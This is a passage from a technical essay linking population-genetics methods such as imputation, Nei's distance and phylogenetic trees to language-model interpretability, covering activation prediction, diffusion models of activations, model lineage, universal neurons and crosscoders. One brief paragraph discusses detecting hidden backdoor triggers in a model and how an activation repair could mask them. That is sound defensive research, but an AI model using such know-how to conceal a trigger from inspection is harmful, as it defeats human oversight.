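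Arrays count a person's alleles but don't show which ones lie on the same chromosome. Programs therefore have to work this out first, a step called phasing, and can use the same model to do it. They then add the probabilities that each of the person's two chromosomes carries the allele to get a dosage, the expected number of copies. If the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/10, the dosage is about 0.77.

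### Measuring accuracy

To test a method, researchers hide some known genotypes, impute them, and calculate r², the squared correlation between the imputed dosages and the hidden genotypes. In an association study, an imputed SNP's chi-square statistic is roughly r² times what it would be if the SNP had been genotyped. The same scaling applies to a neighbour of a causal SNP, where r² is the squared correlation between the two SNPs.

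The share of genotypes predicted correctly is a misleading measure of accuracy for rare variants. If an allele has a frequency of 0.1%, a program that predicts zero copies for everyone is right 99.8% of the time but never finds a carrier. Wienbrandt, Prieß and colleagues (2026), in *A haplotype reference panel constructed from 490,319 UK Biobank genomes*, caution that mean absolute error has the same problem and that r² is unstable in small samples.

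Most studies don't have the true genotypes, so programs estimate r² from their own dosages. Confident predictions give dosages that vary between people about as much as real genotypes would, while uncertain predictions give everyone a dosage close to the average. The estimate compares the variance of the dosages with the variance expected of real genotypes, so it is reliable only if the program's confidence is justified. Wienbrandt and colleagues compared their UK Biobank panel with TOPMed, an American panel of 133,597 people. For African samples, the UK Biobank panel had the higher estimated r², but genotypes imputed with TOPMed were more accurate in every frequency range. Each panel came with its own software, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

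Better imputation can change a study's conclusions. Wienbrandt and colleagues used different reference panels to re-impute an Italian study of 835 people with severe COVID-19 and 1,255 healthy controls. Only the UK Biobank panel gave a significant association at the best-established risk region, on chromosome 3. The SNP with the strongest association was also the strongest in three larger studies. SuSiE ranked this SNP first with the UK Biobank panel but fourth with TOPMed.

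### Rare variants and underrepresented groups

The newest panels are accurate for much rarer variants than earlier ones. *A 515,579-Genome Reference Panel Improves Rare-Variant Imputation Across Multiple Underrepresented Populations* (Ivankovic, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel that combines two American collections. About half of the participants most resemble non-European populations. The panel was more accurate than TOPMed for every ancestry group except Africans.

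Older panels did much worse for some groups. *A diverse ancestrally-matched reference panel increases genotype imputation accuracy* compared four panels on people from Thailand. A study of 43,000 people from 123 populations matched each population with a European control group, according to the Keck School of Medicine of USC. It found substantially lower accuracy for populations in Papua New Guinea, Thailand, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. *High-quality Population-specific Haplotype-resolved Reference Panel in the Genomic and Pangenomic Eras* reports its figures for Europeans and Papua New Guineans, which are estimates made without the true genotypes:

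| Panel | People | Allele frequency | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivankovic and colleagues | Several ancestry groups | Down to 0.2% | Above 0.8 |
| Ivankovic and colleagues | African ancestry in the US | Down to 0.006% | Above 0.8 |
| Ivankovic and colleagues | European ancestry | Down to 0.002% | Above 0.8 |
| GenomeAsia | Thai | Below 1% | 0.28 |
| 1000 Genomes | Thai | Below 1% | 0.23 |
| TOPMed | Thai | Below 1% | 0.20 |
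| TOPMed | European | 1–5% | 0.93 |
| TOPMed | Papua New Guinean | 1–5% | 0.62 |

Accuracy is low partly because a program can't impute a variant that its panel doesn't contain. An allele with a frequency of 0.01% would be absent from about 61% of panels of 2,504 people, while a panel of 490,319 people would contain about 98 copies. *Rare coding variants from ADSP R5 whole-genome sequencing implicate novel genes*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, selected 9,396 rare variants to examine more closely. A panel built from the study's own genomes could impute only 2,374 of them, and TOPMed could impute 1,612. Among the variants that both could impute, the median r² was 0.24 for the study's panel and 0.16 for TOPMed.

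Even when the panel contains a rare variant, the measured SNPs may not reveal who carries it. Suppose 50 panel haplotypes match a chromosome at all the measured SNPs nearby, and one of them has the variant. The program gives every chromosome with this SNP pattern a 2% chance of having the variant. If 1% of chromosomes have the pattern, and one in 50 of those carries the variant, r² is only about 0.02. A larger panel can help because rare variants are mostly young, so carriers share long stretches of DNA around them. With enough close relatives in the panel, the length of the match can distinguish carriers from non-carriers.

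People from underrepresented groups have fewer close relatives in the panel, so the program has to assemble their chromosomes from short pieces of more distant relatives' chromosomes. Variants may occur in different combinations in those relatives, and the panel may lack variants found mainly in the underrepresented group. People of European ancestry make up 60.7% of the participants in high-quality panels. *Sequencing of 53,831 diverse genomes from the NHLBI TOPMed Program* reports that an earlier version of TOPMed included 97,256 people, of whom 47,159 were classified as European and 1,184 as East Asian.

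A smaller reference panel can be more accurate than a larger one if it better matches the study population. In *Evaluation of imputation performance of multiple reference panels*, an expanded 1000 Genomes panel imputed common variants in 1,814 Pakistanis more accurately than TOPMed, which is 30 times larger. Combining the two panels gave the best balance of accuracy and coverage.

### Painting chromosomes

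Imputation uses the copied haplotypes only to predict alleles, but the same model can be used to find out who is related to whom, a method called chromosome painting. *Inference of Population Structure using Dense Haplotype Data* (Lawson, Hellenthal and colleagues, 2012) treats each person in turn as the recipient and everyone else as a potential donor. The model divides the recipient's chromosomes into chunks, each copied from the donor who seems to be the closest relative at that point. The expected numbers of chunks from each donor form the recipient's row in a table called the coancestry matrix.

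If the model picks a new donor at every SNP, each chunk is a single SNP, and all the donors with the recipient's allele share it almost equally. An allele that 500 donors carry adds about 1/500 of a chunk to each, while one that two donors carry adds about half a chunk to each, so sharing a rare allele counts for more. Lawson and colleagues showed that this version of the matrix contains almost all the information that PCA and STRUCTURE use.

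Letting the chunks span many SNPs adds information. Two donors may match a recipient at the same number of SNPs, but only a long unbroken match, not scattered ones, suggests a recent common ancestor. In data on 641,000 SNPs from 938 people around the world, the method distinguished 226 groups. Some reflected differences between continents, and others differences between families. The badMIXTURE check for misleading admixture plots uses painting to build its profiles.

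Chromosome painting always assigns a donor, even when the closest relative in the sample is distant. Adding people to the sample can therefore change someone's apparent relatives, much as it can move groups on a principal components plot.

### Splitting activations into predictable and novel parts

Neighbouring tokens are informative about each other too, because they usually share a language, a topic and a speaker. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how well a weighted sum of up to 100 preceding activations could reproduce the current one in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The best sums captured up to about 80% of its variance.

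This is not comparable with an imputation r², because the weights depend on the activation being reconstructed. In two dimensions, any two earlier activations that point in different directions can reproduce a third exactly, even if it is unrelated to them. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 100 random directions would capture only about 4% of the variance if it were spread evenly. But real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so a fair baseline would use 100 activations from an unrelated passage.

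Lubana and colleagues also argue that ordinary SAEs are badly suited to language, because their training objective treats each token's latents as independent of the previous token's. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, works as follows:

1. An attention layer compares the current activation with the earlier ones and gives each earlier one a weight. The weights are not negative and sum to one.
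2. The weighted average, after some processing, gives the predictable part.
3. Subtract the predictable part from the activation, and use an SAE encoder to describe what is left with a few latents. This is the novel part.
4. Add the two parts to reconstruct the activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error, with a sparsity penalty on the novel part only.

The first two steps resemble imputation. In the example with three SNPs, the copying model gives the four reference haplotypes weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, and the predicted allele is their weighted average. But the copying model sets the weights without using the missing allele, whereas the attention layer receives the whole activation. Lubana and colleagues don't discuss imputation, so the comparison is an inference from the two methods.

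They trained the method on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B and measured how much variance it explained:

| Method | Stories | Web text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE (best of three) | 72% | 79% | 75% |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 73% | 79% | 75% |
| Its predictable part alone | 11% | 17% | 14% |
| Its novel part alone | 64% | 66% | 65% |
| Separate version with no novel part | 29% | 40% | 33% |

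The full method explained about as much variance as the best ordinary SAE. The predictable part made up 74–81% of the reconstruction by length but explained only 11–17% of the variance. Anything constant adds nothing to variance, so much of the predictable part may hardly change from one activation to another. Lubana and colleagues consider the 74–81% consistent with their earlier figure of 80%, but the earlier figure was a share of variance, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

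The predictable part seems to capture information that lasts across tokens. In 50 synthetic stories, it was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events, while the novel part and ordinary SAEs showed little of this pattern. It also separated the user's text from the assistant's in chatbot conversations. In the invented French sentence "le chat dort", we would expect the predictable part to hold most of the information about the language, and the novel part to hold most of the information about the animal.

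There is less evidence that the network uses this split. In one experiment, Lubana and colleagues gave Gemma a long random walk around a three-by-three grid of unrelated words, until its predictions followed the grid. They then replaced the final token's representation with the one for another word. When they used the predictable part, the predictions changed as expected for four of the nine words. The replacement didn't work with the novel part or with ordinary SAEs. They leave larger intervention tests to future work.

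### A generative model of activations

A reference panel shows which combinations of alleles occur in real people. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a network to learn which activations occur in a real language model. They used one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model as it processed web text. Their network is a diffusion model, the kind of system that many image generators use. Training mixes a real activation x with random noise ε:

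z = (1 − t)x + tε

The amount of noise, t, varies from 0 to 1. The network takes z and t as input and learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate a new activation, it starts from pure noise and takes many small steps opposite to the predicted direction.

Luo and colleagues wanted to repair activations that steering had pushed too far. This can make a model repeat itself or write nonsense, perhaps because the later layers have never encountered such activations. The repair has three steps:

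1. Steer the activation as usual.
2. Mix it with an equal amount of noise, so that t is 0.5.
3. Remove the noise in 20 steps with the diffusion model, and let the language model continue from the result.

The repair was tested on 500 randomly chosen SAE directions in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Another language model graded the answers for fluency and for how well they expressed the intended concept. At equal fluency, answers produced with the repair expressed the concept more strongly than those produced without it. The repair also helped steer a chat version of the model towards three personality traits.

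Luo and colleagues checked whether the generated activations were realistic using the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets of data. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance from real activations was 0.53 for the largest diffusion model and 1.99 for SAE reconstructions, while two sets of real activations were 0.22 apart. But Gaussian samples with the right averages and covariances would also score almost perfectly, so the steering results are better evidence that the diffusion model learned more than these two statistics.

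In one test, researchers mixed real activations with an equal amount of noise, restored them, and put them back into the larger Llama model. This raised the model's loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for SAE reconstructions. But the two methods lose information in different ways, so the comparison doesn't show which one describes activations better.

The diffusion model's training loss fell steadily toward a floor of 0.52 as computation increased, and the gap to the floor halved with each 60-fold increase. The largest version had 3.3 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the language model it described.

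The diffusion model's own neurons were also informative. Luo and colleagues looked for the single best neuron or latent for each of 113 yes-or-no properties of a text. On the larger Llama model, the average AUC was 0.87 for the diffusion model's neurons, 0.82 for Llama's neurons and 0.76 for SAE latents. But the diffusion model's neurons aren't part of Llama, so a good score doesn't mean Llama has a matching variable.

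### Predictions and unusual cases

Imputation predicts values that exist but that nobody measured. Activations have no such gaps, because researchers can record every value. In Temporal Feature Analysis, the novel part of an activation is what one attention layer didn't reproduce from the earlier activations. This part isn't random, because the text determines the activations. A more powerful method would leave a different remainder.

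Interpretability researchers often lack a label for a text, such as whether it is sarcastic. A probe can predict the label from activations, just as imputation predicts an unmeasured SNP from measured ones. The labelled training texts act as the reference panel. Geneticists report imputation accuracy separately by allele frequency and ancestry. Researchers could likewise report probe accuracy by how rare the property is and by type of text, since a good overall score could hide failures on rare properties or unfamiliar kinds of text.

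Hiding known values could also help explain an SAE's reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues predicted the error from the activation that contained it. A researcher could instead hide that activation and predict its error from the surrounding tokens. If this worked, it would show that the error contains something that persists through the passage, such as a topic the dictionary lacks. A failed prediction would be less informative, because a real feature might occur on only one token.

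Predictions also favour typical values. A chromosome with a 2% chance of carrying a rare variant gets a dosage of 0.02 even if it carries the variant. This is acceptable in a study of thousands of people, but a doctor looking for one patient's rare mutation has to sequence the patient's DNA.

Luo and colleagues' repair also removes most of a change in directions where real activations vary little. Suppose real activations follow a bell curve in each direction, and steering moves an activation six units from the average. If real activations have a standard deviation of one unit in that direction, the repair brings it back to about 4.2 units, on average. If their standard deviation is only 0.1, it comes back to about 0.6. Directions with little variation can still strongly influence a model's answers, as in Gurnee and colleagues' experiment.

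For steering, this may be a reasonable tradeoff for fluent text. It would be a mistake when checking a model for a hidden trigger, a rare phrase that makes it misbehave, because the repair could make the activations that reveal the trigger look ordinary. For that purpose, the distance between an activation and its prediction may be more useful than the prediction. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual activations, but they haven't tested this.

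A high loss could also mean that the training data contained little text of that kind. Imputation is less accurate for Papua New Guineans because panels include few of their relatives, not because their genomes are odd. A detector trained mostly on English web pages might flag a Basque contract for the same reason. Researchers should therefore first compare a suspicious activation with others from similar text.

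## What related models share

Many models, unlike tokens and texts, are derived from other models. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training its existing weights further on new data. They also distil models by training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Inheritance is therefore literal when each row of the table is a whole model, and researchers studying this case have openly borrowed from population genetics.

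### Nei's distance between two models

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method that geneticists use to work out how populations are related. It treats models as populations, contexts (the openings of texts) as genes, and the tokens that follow as alleles. An allele's frequency corresponds to the probability that a model gives to a token, which researchers can estimate by sampling from the model repeatedly.

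The method uses a measure of similarity from the geneticist Masatoshi Nei. If P₁(a|g) is the probability that model 1 continues context g with token a, the similarity is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

where each sum covers all the contexts and tokens. The distance is −log S. Take a single context with two possible tokens, to which one model gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and another gives 0.6 and 0.4:

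S = (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) / √((0.8² + 0.2²) × (0.6² + 0.4²)) = 0.56 / 0.595 = 0.94

The distance is about 0.06. It would be zero for identical models and infinite for models that never produced the same token.

With many contexts, the formula adds up the terms from all of them before dividing, so predictable contexts count for more. A context where both models are nearly certain of the same token adds about 1 to each sum, while one where both spread their probability evenly over 100 tokens adds only 0.01. But a context that is too predictable, such as "May the force be with", can't be used to distinguish models, because nearly all of them continue it in the same way. For their contexts, Yax and colleagues took lines from collections of mathematical text and computer code and cut each one off between its 20th and 100th character. To compare models that divide text into tokens differently,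 they used the first four characters of the continuation instead of the first token.

Taking too few samples makes models look less similar than they are. Suppose two identical models give the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 in every context. With one sample per context, their samples would match 68% of the time, and their estimated similarity would be about 0.68 instead of 1. With 32 samples per context, it would be about 0.99. Yax and colleagues chose 128 contexts with 32 samples each, which takes about a tenth as many tokens as running MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge.

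### Trees of models

They drew a tree from the distances using neighbour joining, a standard method in genetics. It repeatedly joins two entries that are close to each other relative to their distances from everything else, then treats the pair as a single entry.

The first test used five models descended from Mistral 7B whose developers had disclosed how they made them. The method recovered the true tree. Five models can form 105 different rooted trees, so this is unlikely to be luck. When the contexts were code instead of mathematics, the method still got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place.

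The full study covered 111 open models and 45 closed ones. Most of these closed models were available only through chat interfaces, which add hidden text to each prompt, so Yax and colleagues drew a separate tree for the closed models. In both trees, models mostly grouped with their own families. The Llama models also separated by version and size.

OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models appeared close together even though they come from different developers and don't share starting weights. Yax and colleagues point out that all three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Some early GPT-3 models were also nearby, which suggests that they may have been trained on the same archive. A short distance can therefore mean either a common ancestor or common training data.

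The trees also place every model at the tip of a branch. This is reasonable for living species, whose common ancestors are extinct, but the sample included Mistral 7B along with its descendants. An ancestor should appear as a tip on a very short branch, so a reader could mistake it for a sibling of its own descendants.

Yax and colleagues also used the similarities to predict scores on six benchmarks. They trained the predictor on all families but one and tested it on the remaining one. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.68, and the predictions explained about 48% of the variance. Within single families, the correlation averaged 0.64. Larger models in a family usually score higher, so the predictions may partly reflect size.

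### LLM DNA

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compared 305 models from 153 organisations. Their method works on whole responses instead of single tokens:

1. Give every model the same 600 prompts, drawn from six datasets of questions and reasoning problems.
2. Use a separate network to turn each response into a vector, so that responses with similar meanings have similar vectors.
3. Join a model's 600 vectors end to end.
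4. Multiply the result by a fixed table of random numbers, which gives a much shorter vector but roughly preserves the distances between models.

Wu and colleagues call this short vector the model's DNA and prove that it has a property they call inheritance. An earlier version of *LLM DNA* defines evolution as any change that keeps a model's behaviour within a set distance of the original, and lists fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning as examples. Inheritance then means that models with similar behaviour have similar vectors, whether or not one descends from the other. In biological terms, the vector describes a model's traits, and the weights are closer to DNA because a fine-tuned model receives them from its parent.

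To test the vectors, Wu and colleagues took 83 pairs of models that the Hugging Face website lists as related and 83 random pairs that they assumed were unrelated. They trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest:

| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Assume models are related if they come from the same organisation | 59% | 0.61 |
| PhyloLM distances | 74% | 0.79 |
| LLM DNA | 92% | 0.98 |
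| LLM DNA, with random words as prompts | 95% | 0.99 |

This test is probably easier than settling a real dispute about a model's origin. Two models picked at random from 305 usually differ in many ways, whereas a dispute might concern two chat models of the same size with similar training data. Each test set also had only about 33 pairs. If a base model appeared in both the training and test pairs, the classifier might have learned to recognise that model's family instead of relatedness in general.

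Wu and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompts doesn't affect the structure of the distances. However, the distances they computed from two separate sets of prompts had a correlation of 0.78, so each set of distances explains only about 61% of the variance in the other.

The distances are also a poor guide to how much training separates two models. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on ten mathematics problems moved its vector by 0.69, and fine-tuning it on 10,000 moved it by only 0.80. Wu and colleagues infer from long branches in their tree that the Qwen and Gemma families evolve faster than Llama. Since ten examples can account for most of a branch, its length measures the change in behaviour rather than the amount of training.

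Both methods compare outputs, so they work on closed models. But neither shows which features the models share, because two models can compute the same answers in different ways.

### Neurons and latents in separate models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for shared neurons in five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through each copy and, for each neuron in the first copy, found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four. With so many neurons, some will match well by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation they could get with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer.

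Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. In GPT-2 small, 4.2% did. The shared neurons usually had a clear meaning. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another to medical text. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, such neurons appeared early in training and over 80% remained universal at later stages. Ablating them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

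The models may still have much in common despite the low percentages, because a feature can be a direction that involves many neurons. Two networks might contain the same features in the same arrangement but rotated, and then hardly any neurons would match. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports evidence of this. An SAE trained on one copy of a small network failed badly on a copy with a different random seed, but worked again after the researchers rotated the activations. In Pythia-70M, the SAE explained 85–99% of the variance in the internal layers after rotation. Explained variance can exaggerate the agreement, though, if a few directions hold most of the variance.

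In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each latent in one model's SAE with the most similarly firing latent in another model's SAE. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs.

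They then tested whether the remaining latents were arranged similarly in both models. For one pair of layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the similarity score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they shuffled the pairings. A second measure, which compares the distances between latents, gave 0.195, which was lower but still far above chance. These results apply only to the minority of latents that were matched, and each comparison was between models with the same tokenizer, mostly from the same family.

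The SAEs may also cause a missing match, since Paulo and Belrose found that even two SAEs trained on the same model can have mostly different latents.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for several models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. For a base model and the chat model that developers made from it, each latent has a single strength but two directions:

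x̂_base = b_base + f₁d₁,base + … + fₘdₘ,base

x̂_chat = b_chat + f₁d₁,chat + … + fₘdₘ,chat

A latent whose base direction has zero length plays no part in reconstructing the base model's activations. Such "chat-only" latents therefore seemed to be features that chat training had created.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many were artefacts of the sparsity penalty. For each latent, the original crosscoder adds this quantity to the training objective, multiplied by λ:

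fⱼ(‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖)

The penalty can cause two errors. The first is complete shrinkage, in which a latent's weaker direction shrinks to zero. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 3 to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's, always at the same strength, and the penalty's weight λ is 1. If the crosscoder reconstructs a contribution of length a with one of length c, the loss is (a − c)² + c, which is lowest at c = a − 0.5, or at c = 0 if a is below 0.5. The chat contribution therefore shrinks to 2.5 and the base contribution to 0, so a feature that both models have looks chat-only.

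The other error is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared feature with separate chat-only and base-only latents. If a feature has a length of 2 in both models, one shared latent has a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4, the same as the total for two separate latents. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

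Latent scaling tests whether a chat-only latent really is specific to the chat model. It finds the multiple of the latent's contribution to the chat model that best fits the base model's activations, then divides this by the best multiple for the chat model. The ratio is near zero if the latent is specific to chat and near one if both models have it equally. The test detects shrinkage when applied to the base model's reconstruction error, and decoupling when applied to the reconstruction.

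On Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. The fix is to replace the penalty with a limit that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of texts. This removes the pressure to shrink directions. It also favors one shared latent over two separate latents for the same feature, since two would use up more of the limit. Most chat-only latents from this version passed. They included latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and several reasons for refusing a request.

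An intervention by Minder and colleagues supported the remedy. They added chat latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and compared its predictions with the real chat model's. At the start of a response, the half of the latents with the most chat-specific directions closed 50% of the gap between the models, and the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, latent scaling identified the useful latents, but ranking them by their directions didn't.

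Even the improved crosscoder missed a lot. Over whole responses, the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than all the latents combined did. The method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different text.

Geneticists have to be similarly careful about alleles that seem to belong to one population, since a small sample from another population can easily miss a rare allele. In both cases a weak signal can look absent, though Minder and colleagues don't make this comparison.

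### One dictionary for unrelated families

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applied crosscoders to models with different architectures, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Ordinary crosscoders favour shared latents because every latent can help reconstruct both models. The paper therefore reserved some latents for each model and fixed those latents' directions in the other model at zero. On synthetic data, this method found more of the features exclusive to one model but usually produced more false positives. In the real models, it found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Steering with these latents changed the models' answers accordingly.

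The share of latents reserved for each model is a setting (5% in the main experiment), so it can't show how much the models differ. Exclusive latents can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues had found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these latents tend to fire often and have several meanings.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary on four small models from separate families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. It explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for four separate SAEs. To see whether the models used the same latents, Ognev and colleagues counted the tokens n₁ to n₄ on which each model selected a latent, and computed an effective number of models:

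(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)² / (n₁² + n₂² + n₃² + n₄²)

The score uses the same formula as the participation ratio that geneticists use for linked markers. A latent that all four models select equally often scores 4. If one model selects a latent on 100 tokens and the other three select it on ten each, it scores 1.6. Most latents scored close to 4.

However, the training encourages this result, because it makes all four models use the same latents for each piece of text and rewards the dictionary when one model's strengths can reconstruct another model's activations. Ognev and colleagues therefore also selected latents for each model separately, and the strengths still agreed more closely across models than those of separately trained SAEs. They claim only that a shared dictionary is possible for these four models, and note that researchers disagree about how far models converge on the same representations.

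*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes another shared SAE, which selects 32 latents at a time. For matched inputs, any two of its four models had about 24 of the 32 in common. The overlap was just as large for OLMo, which the researchers added after training the SAE. This is better evidence that the dictionary isn't tailored to its original models, although an adapter first had to translate OLMo's activations into the common format.

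Models can also share latents because they all process the same text. A latent that detects a particular word could work in any of them, regardless of what that model has learned. Adding an untrained network with random weights to the comparison would show how much agreement to expect from the input alone.

The percentages in these studies can't be compared directly. Five copies of GPT-2 trained on the same data shared about 1% of their neurons, while a common dictionary for four model families kept 97% of the explained variance. The first figure is the share of individual neurons that happen to match, while the second measures how well a dictionary designed for sharing can reconstruct activations.

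### Five relatives are not five replications

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in a base model and then in five models fine-tuned from it. The five later findings aren't independent, because each model started with the feature in its weights. The findings show that fine-tuning didn't remove it.

If the results from n models have a correlation of r with each other, their average is only as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent models:

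| Correlation between results | 5 models | 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, testing more relatives can never be worth more than two independent models.

It isn't always obvious that two models are related. Jiralerspong and Bricken found latents for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in both Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The second is a Qwen3 model that DeepSeek trained further on answers from its own larger model. The two latents may therefore have a single origin in the training of the base model from which both models descend. Finding the latent in that base model would support this, while its absence would suggest that later training added it to each model.

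Geneticists either remove close relatives from a sample or use a mixed model that accounts for relatedness. Interpretability researchers could test one model from each family. Yax and colleagues in effect did this by leaving out whole families when they predicted benchmark scores. Researchers could also use PhyloLM similarities in place of genetic relatedness in a mixed model, with the usual risk of removing part of the signal.

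Models from different families have separate weights but can still share training data. If OPT and Pythia both have a feature, it may be useful for predicting almost any English text, or it may reflect a page that appears many times in Common Crawl. Comparing Gurnee and colleagues' five models can't distinguish these explanations, since all five had the same training data. A better experiment would train several networks from different seeds on each of two datasets with no shared documents. Features that appeared only in networks trained on one of the datasets would then be products of that data. For recent models, even separate web collections may not be independent, because the web now contains a lot of text generated by earlier models.

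### Models with more than one parent

In a tree, each model has one immediate ancestor. A merged model has two or more, because merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. It resembles a person of mixed ancestry more than a new species. Yax and colleagues left merging for later research.

Distances between four models can reveal the problem. Suppose models A, B and C are all 10 units apart, and M, a merger of A and B, is 5 units from each parent and 10 from C. Divide the four into two pairs in each possible way and add the two distances:

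- A with B, and C with M: 10 + 10 = 20
- A with M, and B with C: 5 + 10 = 15
- B with M, and A with C: 5 + 10 = 15

If the distances came from a tree, the two largest totals would be equal. Here one total is larger than both others, so no tree fits, although neighbour joining would still produce one. Geneticists use related comparisons of four populations to detect mixing. With real models, sampling errors would keep the totals from matching exactly, so a researcher would have to repeat the calculation on different sets of contexts to see whether the discrepancy persists.

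Distillation creates a different kind of second parent, because a student can learn a teacher's habits without receiving any of its weights, somewhat as bacteria can acquire genes from unrelated neighbours. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek models lie near other Qwen models, and took this as confirmation of inheritance, but their tree cannot also show DeepSeek's influence. Comparing weights would miss the teacher, while comparing outputs might place a heavily distilled student beside its teacher and miss the model that supplied its weights. Using both comparisons would give a better chance of finding both parents.
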